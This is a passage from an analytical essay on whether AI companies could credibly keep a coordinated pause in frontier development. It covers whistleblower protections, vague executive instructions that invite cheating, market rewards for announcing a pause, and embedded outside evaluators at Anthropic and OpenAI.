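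Many of these employees care about the issue. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. But employees would find it much harder to expose a secret than to sign a letter that their chief executive has also signed.

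Anthropic's policy gives potential whistleblowers some protection. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, the company promises not to retaliate, and it may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted version of each regular risk report. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received that version. Anthropic said it made the change because of its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Those reasons are sensible, but fewer people can now notice a discrepancy. When the company confirms a breach that creates a serious safety risk, it must tell its board but doesn't have to tell the public.

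Other differences could make cheating easier. People in the delegation experiments cheated more when they could give a vague instruction. An executive who told staff to respect the pause but "not lose ground" would be giving a similarly vague instruction, and could later be sincerely surprised by how staff had carried it out.

Developers may also be less free to talk than the subjects in Konstanz, whose continued conversation helped sustain cooperation. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei has asked for a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A government in that role could hear both sides' explanations and demand evidence for them.

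Finally, announcing a pause may be less expensive than it appears. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei disclosed the delay in pretraining. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news. But if markets or customers reward a pause, a company can profit from announcing one even if it doesn't fully follow through, so rivals have less reason to trust the announcement alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

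### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the most direct attempt so far to let outsiders see what a developer is doing. They are staff of independent organizations who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment.

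Anthropic and OpenAI have different arrangements with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

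Admitting evaluators is better evidence of good intentions than announcing a pause, because a company that planned to cheat would have more to fear from evaluators. If, for example, 90% of honest developers and 30% of dishonest ones would admit evaluators, someone who initially gave a developer a 50% chance of being honest should raise that to 75% after it admits them. The evidence would be weaker if the developer could choose what the evaluators saw, since a dishonest one could show them only the parts of the company where nothing was wrong. Access like an employee's is therefore better evidence of intent than access within an agreed scope.

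Evaluators could also bring developers closer to the conditions of the experiment in which players saw each other's real intentions. But those players saw the intentions directly and immediately, whereas a rival developer would have to wait for an evaluator's report. A delay of a few weeks in publication might not matter for safety research, but during a six-week pause it could last until the hidden lead was secure.

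Confidentiality could limit what an evaluator can tell rival developers, even when it knows whether a developer has kept its commitment. Anthropic's policy bars the outside experts who review its risk reports from disclosing details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. If developers had agreed not to train larger models, their rivals would want to know the size. Reviewers can still publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct, so they could probably report that the company had broken the agreement without giving the supporting figures. Rivals would then have to trust the reviewer's judgement, including its interpretation of the agreement.

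METR works inside both companies, so it could help with a mutual pause. Each developer now has to guess what the other is doing, but METR could apply the same definition of a pause to both and report whether each had kept to it. It would need permission, because its current task is to assess risk, not to monitor an agreement between the two. It also could not report on developers that had not given it access, and a breach by one of them could put the others under suspicion.
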